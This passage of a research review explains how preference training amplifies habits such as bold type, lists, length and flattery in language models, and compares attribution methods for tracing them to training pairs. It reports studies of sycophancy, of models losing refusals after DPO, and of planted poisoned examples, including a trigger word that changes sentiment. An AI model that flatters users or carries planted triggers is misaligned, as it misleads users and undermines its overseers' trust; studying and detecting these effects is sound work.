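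The baseline's preference for bold type is harder to interpret. The researchers say they deleted every pair containing the formats, and they take the remaining 57.5 percent as evidence that filtering isn't enough. But that figure is only about two standard errors from an even split. The text of the 2025 version also describes a different filter, based on the gap between the two answers' quality scores, while the caption of its results still describes the deletion. If the pairs were deleted, the remaining preference may come from Llama-3-8B-it, the Meta chat model that the reward models started from, which already used both formats heavily.

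### From the reward model to the assistant

The researchers then trained assistants using the baseline reward model and three others with planted preferences, one for lists, one for bold type and one for both.

The simplest test used best-of-N sampling, as Sharma and colleagues had, with answers from Llama-3-8B-it. When the reward model that favoured both formats chose from more candidates, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. This change came entirely from selection, because the assistant was not updated.

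For DPO, the same chat model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the answers each reward model scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers. All four resulting assistants used both formats more than the starting model did. The assistant trained with planted bold used more bold type than the baseline assistant, and the one trained with both formats planted used more of both. Since the rest of the procedure was the same, these differences are good evidence that the planted pairs caused part of the habit.

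The baseline assistant's reward model chose lists in 51 percent of altered pairs, which is as close to neutral as the test can detect, yet the assistant still wrote more lists after training. The most likely reason, which the formula leaves out, is that Llama's fuller or clearer answers tend to have lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a developer could remove every formatted answer from the reward model's training data and still end up with an assistant that formats too much.

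They then compared training methods, starting from an SFT model with much weaker habits and using the reward model that favoured both formats. Offline DPO labels all the answers once, before training. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three batches and has the latest version of the assistant write new answers for each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm, has the assistant write new answers throughout and limits the size of each update. The last two rows of the table show models that other teams trained from the same SFT model, using reward models trained on larger preference datasets with no planted pairs.

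| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO, no planted pairs | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO, no planted pairs | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Under iterative DPO, the use of bold type rose from about three of 805 answers to more than a quarter of them. After one batch of about 20,000 prompts, the habit was already about as strong as after offline DPO on all 60,000, so the amount of data doesn't explain the increase. The habit kept growing in later rounds because, in each one, the assistant wrote new answers with more formatting, the reward model scored the most formatted of those highest, and the penalty applied only to changes since the previous round.

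Over the same rounds, the assistant's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2 to 33.1 percent. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose only from 76.9 to 80.5, and its score on a programming test fell slightly. These two tests don't measure everything a user wants from a chat, so the assistant may have become more helpful. But GPT-4 judges the answers on AlpacaEval, and it tends to rate answers higher when they use bold type and lists, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

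The two models trained without planted pairs also picked up the formats, so ordinary preference data was evidently enough. RLHFlow's model used more bold type than any of the researchers' own. It remains unclear which part of the data caused the habit, because these two models differ from the others in several ways and nobody retrained them without the pairs in which formatting won.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed that preference pairs can cause a habit by adding pairs and watching the habit grow. An experiment of this kind can't prove that the lists in ChatGPT or Claude came from preference pairs. A habit in a product could have come from SFT examples or web text, although removing suspect SFT examples has failed to get rid of bold text.

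### Length

Needless length was the first of these habits to get much attention. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) investigated how length correlates with reward in this kind of training, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues cite it among the work that had documented the habit before they studied other formats. Several remedies followed. AlpacaEval's operators added a regression that estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Other researchers penalized length during training, or had the reward model give length a separate score that they could later discard.

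Raters still prefer longer answers, and models trained with DPO still learn that preference. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 raters made each choice. When one answer had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one 73 percent of the time. After DPO, the average answer length rose from 289 to 385 tokens for a model with half a billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 for one with 8 billion.

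Not all of that growth in length is a mannerism, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Raters in MultiPref favoured Markdown about as strongly as length. When only one of two answers used Markdown, that answer won roughly 73 percent of the time. Yet DPO barely changed how often the models used it. The smaller model's rate rose from 58.3 to 61.8 percent of answers, which could be due to chance, and the larger model's rate hardly changed.

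The formula would predict an enormous rise in Markdown, so at least one of its assumptions must not hold in this comparison. Only 26 percent of the choices involved a difference in Markdown, compared with 59 percent for length, so DPO had fewer examples to learn from. Raters may also have chosen formatted answers mostly for their content. Ferrara and colleagues did find that the trained models scored existing answers as though they had learned some of the raters' preference for Markdown. A model can therefore learn a preference from its data and still show little of it in what it writes.

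Who wrote the answers may explain why this result differs from that of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, whose assistants came to use lists much more often. Each of their assistants learned from comparisons among its own answers, scored by a reward model with a deliberately introduced bias, while the MultiPref assistant learned from a fixed set of comparisons that people had already made.

### How much of a planted bias can be removed

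Ferrara and colleagues also planted a feature unrelated to quality in the data. They signed UltraFeedback answers with names such as "Emily Miller" or "Greg Miller", using first names that published studies associate with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters then chose between answers based partly on quality and partly on a built-in preference for certain names. DPO raised the small model's probability for women's names from about 50 to 96 percent, and for names associated with Black people from about 50 to 99 percent.

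This allows a direct check of the amplification formula. When raters compared the same answer under two names, they chose the woman's name about 72 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula predicts that the odds would grow by a factor of about 13,000, but they grew by a factor of about 27. Raters chose names associated with Black people about 67 percent of the time, for which the predicted factor is about 1,100 and the actual factor was about 100. A thousand training steps produced only part of the predicted change, but enough to make the habit nearly universal. The weaker preference, for names associated with Black people, also moved the model further, which the formula doesn't account for.

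Their method, BA-DPO, adds a term for each rater's bias to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A) = σ(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B))

Here r is an answer's score, δ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k is how strongly rater k favours the feature. Training estimates these biases along with the model. The model learns less from a pair when the answer with the feature wins, because the bias term accounts for part of the win, and more when that answer loses despite the bias.

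BA-DPO removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift towards the planted names, and an automatic judge rated the answers about as highly as those from ordinary DPO. On MultiPref, it removed about half of the added length. It may have left half of a bias in place, or it may have kept the length that made answers better. Ferrara and colleagues favour something close to the second reading, because the smaller model's scores no longer predicted raters' choices much better when the answers differed in length than when they didn't. For the larger model, some of that gap in accuracy remained.

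A developer has to name the feature in advance. When the researchers named only gender, they removed 28 percent of the shift towards women's names instead of 89 percent, and the other planted bias barely changed. If a developer suppresses one habit that raters like, training may also strengthen another. An older method that penalises length, used at its published strength, cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown rose to 70 percent, higher than under ordinary DPO.

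There is also a mathematical limit on what any method can learn from raters' choices. Suppose every answer with a list gains c points of real merit, and every rater's bias towards lists falls by c. The changes cancel in the formula, so the predicted choices stay the same. Nobody can tell from the choices alone whether lists make answers better or raters share a taste for them. More raters with the same taste won't help, because the method can measure only how raters' biases differ.

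BA-DPO resolves the ambiguity by keeping the feature about as common as it was in the starting model. This is a sensible default for names, but a model that learned to overuse lists during SFT would keep overusing them. The researchers can set a different target where a fair rate exists, as it does for names, but there is no obvious fair rate for lists.

The researchers tried such a target on the DPO model with the planted names. They had it answer about 3,000 new prompts, swapped the names in its signatures to make pairs, and trained it on these pairs using DPO with a fixed correction. This stage used no rater judgments, although preference data had caused the bias. Across three runs, the probability of a woman's name fell from 96 percent to about 50, and the probability of a name associated with Black people fell from 99 percent to about 47.

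### A taste for familiar text

Some habits may come from a broader preference for text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with an assistant that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and tells the same one each time. In the joke, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Many jokes would do equally well, so a slight preference for the most predictable one could decide which joke the assistant tells.

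They model a rater's score for an answer y as

r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer and α is the strength of the taste for familiarity. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, α came out at 0.57, and with another base model, GLM 4.5, at 0.65. Both estimates have a margin of 0.07 and are clearly above zero.

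Matching answers on correctness removes one rival explanation, but the answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. If clear writing is also more predictable, raters who wanted only clarity would produce a positive α. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite psychological research on people's liking for what is familiar and easy to process. That research makes a real taste for familiarity plausible, but it doesn't rule out the clarity explanation.

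Putting their score into the training target gives

trained probability ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the base model would tell one of two equally good jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the trained model would tell the first about 94 percent of the time.

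That calculation overstates what the estimate supports. The researchers measured α with log probabilities averaged per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. With averaging, the exponent is about 1.6 for a joke of ten tokens but only about 1.03 for an answer of 200 tokens, which would hardly change anything. The evidence for a positive α is fairly good, but how much it affects real assistants is still an open question.

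The theory also fits some habits better than others. It could help explain why assistants reuse the same joke or open story after story in nearly the same way. By itself, it would tend to make rare words rarer, so it is a poor explanation for the use of "nuanced", a word the base version of Llama hardly used.

Changing the prompt recovers much of the lost variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked the assistant for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, it gave five different jokes. Across creative writing tasks, variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The trained model could still produce the alternatives, though it rarely did when asked directly.

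Preference training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, depending on the model and dataset, answers can vary more than the text they are meant to match. It also cites work showing that the largest loss of variety comes during DPO in some model families and during SFT, before preference training begins, in others.

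## Finding the training examples behind a habit

A developer looking for the preference pairs that produced a habit may have several hundred thousand to search. Data attribution methods rank training examples by their estimated contribution to a behaviour, which narrows the search. These methods have worked well on safety behaviour. In one test on real preference data, deleting the highest-ranked 8 percent of pairs removed most of a model's new tendency to comply with certain harmful requests.

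There is less evidence on style. Researchers have predicted which features a dataset would amplify and have reversed much of the extra formatting. But no study appears to have ranked preference pairs by their contribution to a formatting habit, deleted the top ones and retrained the model.

### Estimating the effect of dropping an example

The surest way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it. Nobody can afford to do that for each of 378,000 pairs, so researchers estimate the result from a model they already have. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula:

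influence of z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, L(z) is the model's error on it, and φ measures the behaviour, for instance as the model's error on a sample answer that shows the habit. Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. If training on z would shift the weights in a way that makes the sample answer more likely, φ falls and z gets a strongly negative score. The Hessian, H, describes how the training error curves as the weights change, and corrects for how easily training can move the weights in each direction.

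A large model has billions of weights, so practical versions compress the gradients and approximate or skip H. Gradient methods have two known weaknesses that matter when tracing style. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that short answers have larger gradients than long ones, so a ranking that doesn't correct for this partly sorts examples by length, which would be a serious flaw in a search for the causes of wordiness. Kowal and colleagues also point out that starting from a single sample answer favours training examples with similar wording, so a search that started from the decorated egg answer might return pairs about eggs.

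An AI judge is simpler to use. The researcher describes a behaviour, and the judge scores how strongly each answer shows it. This finds examples that show the behaviour, but they are not always the ones a model learns it from. For example, a model that already puts everything in lists would learn little from another answer written as a list.

### Matching internal activity

A third approach compares how a model represents different answers internally. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Texts that the model treats as similar tend to have similar activations. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, in their 2026 study for Goodfire, used activations to match a change in behaviour to the preference pairs that might have caused it:

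1. They collected prompts that the model answered differently before and after DPO.
2. They had the SFT model read both answers to each prompt, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average.
3. They averaged these differences over all the prompts. The result, called a probe, is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
4. They had the same SFT model read the two answers in every preference pair, and subtracted the average for the rejected answer from the average for the chosen one.
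5. They ranked the pairs by how closely each difference pointed in the same direction as the probe.

The measure in the last step is cosine similarity. If b is the probe and d is the difference for one pair, then

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

A score of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If DPO had taught a model to open with compliments, the probe would represent the difference between answers with and without an opening compliment. Pairs should then score above zero if only the chosen answer had one, and below zero if only the rejected answer did.

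All the activations come from the SFT model, so the method doesn't measure how an example changes the weights. It assumes that training moves a model towards whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. Kowal and colleagues show that simple methods of this kind can be derived from an influence function by dropping H and some other terms. The approximation is crude, and retraining is the only way to tell whether it is good enough.

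### A test on lost refusals

Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. DPO had made it refuse certain harmful requests less often. The case was realistic because nobody had planted this behaviour, and the available SFT version let them compare the model before and after DPO.

They built the probe from 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model sometimes answered. To check the probe, they added it to the SFT model's activations while the model wrote, and the model began to comply with such requests. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs, changed the data in several ways, repeated DPO and measured harmful replies to 120 prompts from real users.

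| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Delete the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Deleting the top pairs had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction-following, though it made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Swapping the labels slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Deletion guided by the probe reduced the behaviour more than deleting the same number of pairs at random, so the smaller size of the dataset can't account for the whole effect.

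The 84 percent figure is not directly comparable with the others. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and the researchers identified the four whose chosen answers appeared most often near the top of the ranking. If all 20 had contributed equally, deleting every pair that involved one of those four would remove more than a third of the data. The researchers also selected the four using a different version of the probe, which scored each pair by its closest match to any of the 150 prompts instead of to their average. Each ranking method produced a different set of four models, so the result doesn't identify four particular models as the source of the habit.

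The dataset contained some pairs that favoured compliance and others, ranked lowest, in which the chosen answer was a refusal. Deleting only the pairs that favoured compliance leaves nothing to counteract the refusal pairs. Some of the 63 percent may therefore come from the remaining pairs training the model to refuse, much as swapped pairs would.

Even so, this is good evidence that the preference data caused the change, and it gives some idea of which part was responsible. GPT-4o had graded the answers to each prompt against a rubric. The best-graded answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused, which Xiao and Aranguri interpret as a sign of systematic mislabelling. No human judged the answers directly, so the fault could lie with GPT-4o, with the rubric, or with a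 pool of answers in which some models refused and others didn't. The ranking can't distinguish between these possibilities because it finds suspect pairs without showing why the chosen answers won.

### What the methods cost

On the same task, Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with an AI judge (GPT-5-mini) and an adaptation of LESS, a gradient method. For LESS, they trained a small add-on to the model on 5 percent of the data and compared compressed gradients. The probe did best when they deleted 30,000 pairs, but the judge and LESS did better when they deleted 3,000, the smallest number they tried.

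| Method | Cost of ranking the dataset |
|---|---|
| Probe | about $30 (12 processor-hours) |
| LESS | about $320 (128 processor-hours) |
| AI judge | about $500 |

The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each of 8,000 prompts, about three million in all, and scored them with GPT-5-mini. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge needed only a one-sentence description of what to look for. For a habit that is easy to produce on demand, such as opening with a compliment, a developer could probably build a probe from far fewer answers.

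A judge may be the better choice for a developer who plans to study one habit once. The probe has a clearer advantage for studying many habits, because the developer can store the activations for the preference pairs and compare them with each new probe with almost no extra computation.

### Style in the clusters

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find learned behaviours without choosing one in advance. They took random prompts from real users, calculated how the model's answer to each had changed during DPO, and compared every change with a random sample of preference pairs. They then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of comparison scores.

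Two of the clusters involved the loss of refusals, a third reflected changes in formatting, and a fourth reflected longer greetings. The last two are the study's only findings on style. They show that the method can detect such habits, but the researchers didn't delete the matching pairs and retrain, so the connection to the data is still a correlation. The researchers also don't claim that the clusters alone would have led them back to the original safety problem.

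### Combining gradients and activations

Concept Influence is one of two other methods that combine the approaches. It keeps the gradients and the Hessian but replaces the sample answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait. A search for sycophancy then doesn't depend on the wording of one flattering reply.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as wrong medical advice or faulty code. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top, retrained the model and measured two traits, which they called "evil" and sycophancy. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions. A simpler method, comparing each example's activations with the trait's direction, also did well when the training data resembled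 the test questions, and took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of about 1,160. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data and test questions differed greatly, as with wrong answers to school mathematics problems.

The gradient and activation methods often identified different examples as important. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different kinds of influence. Gradient methods estimate the effect of giving an example more or less weight, while activation methods measure how much an example resembles the trait.

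They also tried real conversations written by people, but used them for SFT and looked only at harmful behaviour. Training on the 5 percent of examples that looked safest gave the same conversational ability score as training on everything, and a lower "evil" score (0.8 against 2.3 out of 100).

Li and colleagues join the activations at the last token of the prompt to a gradient at the first token of the answer. The gradient shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin the answer that way. In one test, they mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones. Across three models, 98 to 100 percent of the top 100 results were planted examples. For LESS, the figure was 43 to 56 percent. Their method also found nearly all the examples planted to make a trigger word change an answer's sentiment, a task on which the gradient methods did little better than chance. It can also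 highlight individual words, such as the wrong chemical symbol in a planted error about silver.

None of the planted behaviours was an ordinary habit of style. Using the first token might work for an opening compliment, which begins there, but it seems a poor way to find the source of a closing summary. Planted examples are also easier to find than natural ones, because they are concentrated in a small part of the data and differ sharply from the rest.

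### Predicting what DPO will amplify

These rankings all start with a behaviour and are used to find its source. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead examine a preference dataset before training and predict which behaviours will become more common. In most of their experiments, they train Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 pairs originally used to train Olmo 3's chat model.

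They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the SFT model's activations and sorted its features into 814 groups that tend to be active together. Movva and colleagues had used a similar tool to explain raters' choices, but with features from a separate embedding model. Features from the model about to be trained should show which differences between answers that model can detect.

For each pair and each group of features, the researchers calculated

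u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the group

A feature counts as active in an answer if it responds to more than 1 percent of the answer's tokens. If a group has ten features, with four active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, u is 0.3. A positive average u across the dataset suggests that DPO will strengthen whatever the group represents.

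To look for narrower effects, they also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the subject and style of their answers, ignoring which answer was chosen. They then compared the average u inside each cluster with the average outside it. Chosen answers are often longer, which makes almost any feature more likely to appear in them, and the comparison removes that general advantage. They kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

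For features across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how the model's answers changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). A second analysis predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt and had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so the model had few examples to learn from.

The R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it comes from prompts in Dolci itself, and predictions for unfamiliar prompts might be worse. It also measures how well the dataset predicts changes in internal features, which only partly correspond to habits a reader would notice. And because it describes the dataset as a whole, it doesn't identify the pairs responsible for a particular change.

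Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the method to developers and announces that the company is building it into its own platform. It argues that a language model reading a dataset has to guess what another model will learn, whereas the features allow direct measurement. This may underrate AI judges, since one beat the probe at the smallest cut in the OLMo 2 test. But the features did reveal behaviours that nobody would have thought to describe to a judge, including a preference for an unusual kind of comic fan fiction.

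Another habit was adding links. In answers to 100 prompts asking for resources on sensitive subjects, the number of links that did not work rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Goodfire attributes this to the model learning what helpful answers look like without learning how to help.

### Formatting

Bhalla and colleagues' most direct evidence on style concerns bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. DPO on Dolci made these more common in the Llama model's answers. The researchers changed the training to discourage one at a time, then searched the new answers for all five. They measured success as

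recovery = (rate after ordinary DPO − rate after changed DPO) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

Recovery is zero if the change made no difference and 100 percent if it cancelled the increase.

Two approaches worked best. One was token filtering, which finds the tokens that carry a style and leaves them out of training. The other was reward shaping, which adds a term to the DPO loss:

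loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected))

Δ is the gap that standard DPO is designed to widen, s measures how much of the style an answer has, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If the chosen answer has more bold type than the rejected one, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so training on that pair pushes the model less toward bold type. BA-DPO uses a bias term similarly. With well-chosen detectors, both approaches brought formatting close to its earlier level and mostly preserved accuracy on reasoning tests.

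The token-filtering result is better evidence about causes than the reward-shaping result. If formatting stops increasing when the formatted tokens no longer count in training, those tokens probably caused the increase. Reward shaping can reduce a habit whatever its cause, and a large enough λ can reduce it below its starting level.

But the researchers often couldn't change one style without changing others. Some detectors meant for a single format detected formatting in general, so a run meant to reduce bold type also reduced tables and emojis. Detectors based on the autoencoder's features were more selective but removed less of the targeted format, possibly because the autoencoder splits bold type into several features for different contexts. The experiment therefore traces heavy formatting to the preference data more convincingly than it traces any one format.

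The answers they searched were also all responses to test questions in mathematics, logic and science. A table may be useful in a logic puzzle, and nobody rated whether the task called for one. The results might differ for tasks such as writing packing lists or condolence notes.

### Flattery about physics

Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic in general, but 15 tests showed little change. The SFT model already scored high. The researchers found few clearly sycophantic pairs in Dolci apart from a small cluster in which people asked confused or speculative physics questions.

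In one of these pairs, the chosen answer begins "Great questions!" and tells the user that being confused is a sign of deep thinking. The rejected answer opens by calling quantum mechanics fascinating, without praising the user. On 100 new prompts of this kind, GPT-5.5 rated the model's praise for the user at 1.32 on a seven-point scale before DPO and 2.18 after. A general sycophancy test would probably have missed this increase.

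Probably no one preferred the praise. Ettinger and colleagues built Dolci by combining pairs of answers from a large and a small model, pairs chosen by a GPT judge, and some synthetic conversations. No human rater chose between the answers, so human taste could have affected the choices only through the models.

The printed examples suggest that the answer pool may be the cause. In another physics pair, the rejected answer defines a photon and then praises itself as accurate and concise, which is the kind of mistake a very small model makes. If the large model flatters people who ask about physics and the small one doesn't, a rule that always prefers the large model rewards flattery by accident. Nobody has tested this, but counting how many pairs in the cluster came from each source would be an easy check.

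Reward shaping lowered the praise score only to 1.80 at the strongest setting, and the improvement wasn't statistically reliable. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that flattery about physics is linked to how the model responds to people in general, and that Dolci has too few examples to separate the two.

### Planted personalities

The researchers had more control over traits they planted themselves. They rewrote about 5 percent of the SFT examples and replaced about 5 percent of the preference pairs to teach the model a trait, such as cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict or mentioning goblins. When taught the goblin trait, the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to the reasoning tests.

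Reward shaping greatly reduced most of the traits, as did two methods that supply the trait artificially during training so that the model doesn't need to learn it. Token filtering worked less well on broad traits, because a trait like cheerfulness can run through a whole paragraph, while a single word like "goblin" is easy to leave out.

Planting a trait in the preference pairs alone wasn't enough. The researchers also had to either put it in the SFT data or weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model and train faster. The second option damaged the model's abilities. The amplification formula would predict this for a habit that starts out extremely rare. Attribution limited to preference pairs can therefore miss part of the cause, because a habit that grew during DPO may have needed SFT to introduce it.

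Reward shaping can also strengthen a trait. As the researchers increased its weight, the model became steadily more playful, and its accuracy on reasoning tests declined. The method can help a developer design a personality, but it doesn't show where an existing one came from.

### From refusals to style

The strongest attribution results are on refusals, and Bhalla and colleagues obtained similar results with four other models. They deleted the 5 percent of pairs in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one, then reran DPO. The table shows the average share of harmful replies across several safety tests.

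| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with 5% of pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, 2026) is more cautious than Goodfire, saying that the researchers traced "part of" the regression to examples in Dolci. That wording fits the evidence. After the deletion, harmful replies in three of the four models fell well below their level before DPO, so the remaining pairs must have been training the models to refuse. Ai2 also attributes the odd fan fiction to Olmo, but Bhalla and colleagues measured that habit, like the formatting and the flattery, in a Llama model trained on Olmo's data.

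The same procedure may not work as well on style. A refusal usually takes up the whole answer, so it dominates the average of the activations. A five-word compliment at the start of a 300-word answer contributes very little to that average, although later tokens may carry some trace of it. Xiao and Aranguri's clusters did pick up longer greetings, but these were probably an easy case, because the reply to a greeting is often little more than a greeting.

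Formatting differences also appear in far more pairs. In MultiPref, the dataset that Ferrara and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the choices involved a difference in Markdown. Deleting all such pairs would remove much of the dataset's information about accuracy and helpfulness. Token filtering may suit formatting better because it keeps the rest of each answer.

Some pairs will rank highest whether or not the data caused the habit, so a list of suspicious pairs doesn't prove anything until somebody retrains the model without them. When Bhalla and colleagues did this for some of the narrower habits, including the invented links, it made little difference.

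Style has the advantage that a program can count bold type or em dashes exactly, without a judge. A researcher could rank the pairs in Dolci by those counts, rank them again with a probe, and then repeat DPO three times, after deleting the top pairs in the first ranking, the same number from the top of the second, or the same number at random. If deleting the probe's top pairs reduced bold type more than deleting those with the highest counts, the probe would have found pairs that teach the habit without displaying it most obviously. If it did no better, developers could use the counts instead of building a probe.

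## Habits that remain when the suspect data is removed

A habit can remain after developers delete the training examples that seem to teach it and retrain the model. One explanation is that, before fine-tuning, a language model can already imitate a helpful assistant character, including how it talks, and that fine-tuning mostly makes the model adopt it. If so, a search for the preference pairs that taught a model to use bold type may fail because no small group of examples taught it.

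### Deleting examples and retraining

Rosser and Lee ran the most direct test, using SFT data. To keep costs down, they trained a small add-on to the midtrained version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model. They picked seven behaviours that had changed: using bold type and other structure, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 test questions for each behaviour.

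The researchers ranked the examples with an AI judge, a probe, a comparison of activations and a version of influence functions. They deleted the top 10 percent of each ranking and retrained, then repeated this with the top 25 percent. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of examples at random. Refusal fell when they deleted its top-ranked examples. For the other six behaviours, targeted deletion generally reduced the behaviour no more than random deletion did. Deleting the examples a probe ranked highest did seem to remove the references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had barely turned the model into an assistant, and the resulting model scored like the midtrained model on everything else too.

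The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Each method deleted 10 percent of the data, which could have included all of these examples, yet the model validated feelings as much as before. For bold type, the researchers didn't need to rank the examples. They removed the asterisks that mark bold from every example, and the share of answers with bold type still didn't fall.

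That is odd even if the habit began before SFT, because a model that imitates thousands of answers without bold type should learn to use less of it. The examples kept their headings and lists, which usually appear alongside bold type, and this may have preserved the habit. The training may also have been too short to undo an established habit.

The attribution methods can work. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, and using the probe's ranking reduced it to 2.7 percent. Random deletion reduced it only to 13.9 percent. In this test, though, the risky advice made up half the data and came from a single source.

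### Training on code alone

Rosser and Lee also tried the reverse, keeping only the coding problems. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, although bold type and the validation of feelings were weaker. The seventh, refusal, didn't increase until the researchers added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data.

Solutions to coding problems contain few if any attempts to comfort a distressed user, so the model can hardly have learned to do this from examples in them. Rosser and Lee suspect that almost any chat data moves the model towards acting as an assistant, and that it adopts the other behaviours as part of that role.

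To test whether the midtrained model already had these habits, researchers cut off the published reasoning model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. For most behaviours, it continued in the same way, so it already had the habit. The exceptions were refusal and the validation of feelings, which SFT does seem to have taught. SFT seems to have taught "Your feelings are valid" through so many examples, or such indirect ones, that no filter could find them.

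### A character the model already knows

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the general theory. To predict text well, a model in pretraining has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds speak and act. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The theory predicts that training on a prompt and answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

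Training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people, because someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappears if the prompts ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions. By the same reasoning, a careful solution to a coding problem suggests a patient professional, who might also format answers neatly and present both sides.

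Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found signs of this character inside models. They had three models answer 240 questions in 275 roles and recorded their activations. The largest difference between roles ran from ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, and the models' ordinary assistant voice was close to the consultants' end. One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, has a public base version. When the researchers had that version read the same answers, the main differences between roles were nearly identical. Pushing base models' activations towards the assistant end made them favour characters such as consultants and coaches.

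Sycophancy can also be traced to early pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted working directions in Olmo 3 7B's activations that represent four traits, including sycophancy and humour, after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished chat model's activations still strengthened the traits. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters can change the assistant's traits.

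A model that can represent flattery this early doesn't need to learn it from preference data, but preference data may still determine how often it flatters. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues pushed Olmo 3 towards sycophancy, the push had less effect after DPO than after SFT. This measures how easily researchers can make the model sycophantic, which may differ from how sycophantic it is without the push.

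None of these studies of characters measured bullet points or pet words. Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence from inside models may be biased towards their theory, because representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Under their theory, post-training refines the Assistant, so preference pairs could still make the character chattier or more flattering. The theory conflicts only with the stronger claim that each habit has its own set of examples.

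### The same test on preference pairs

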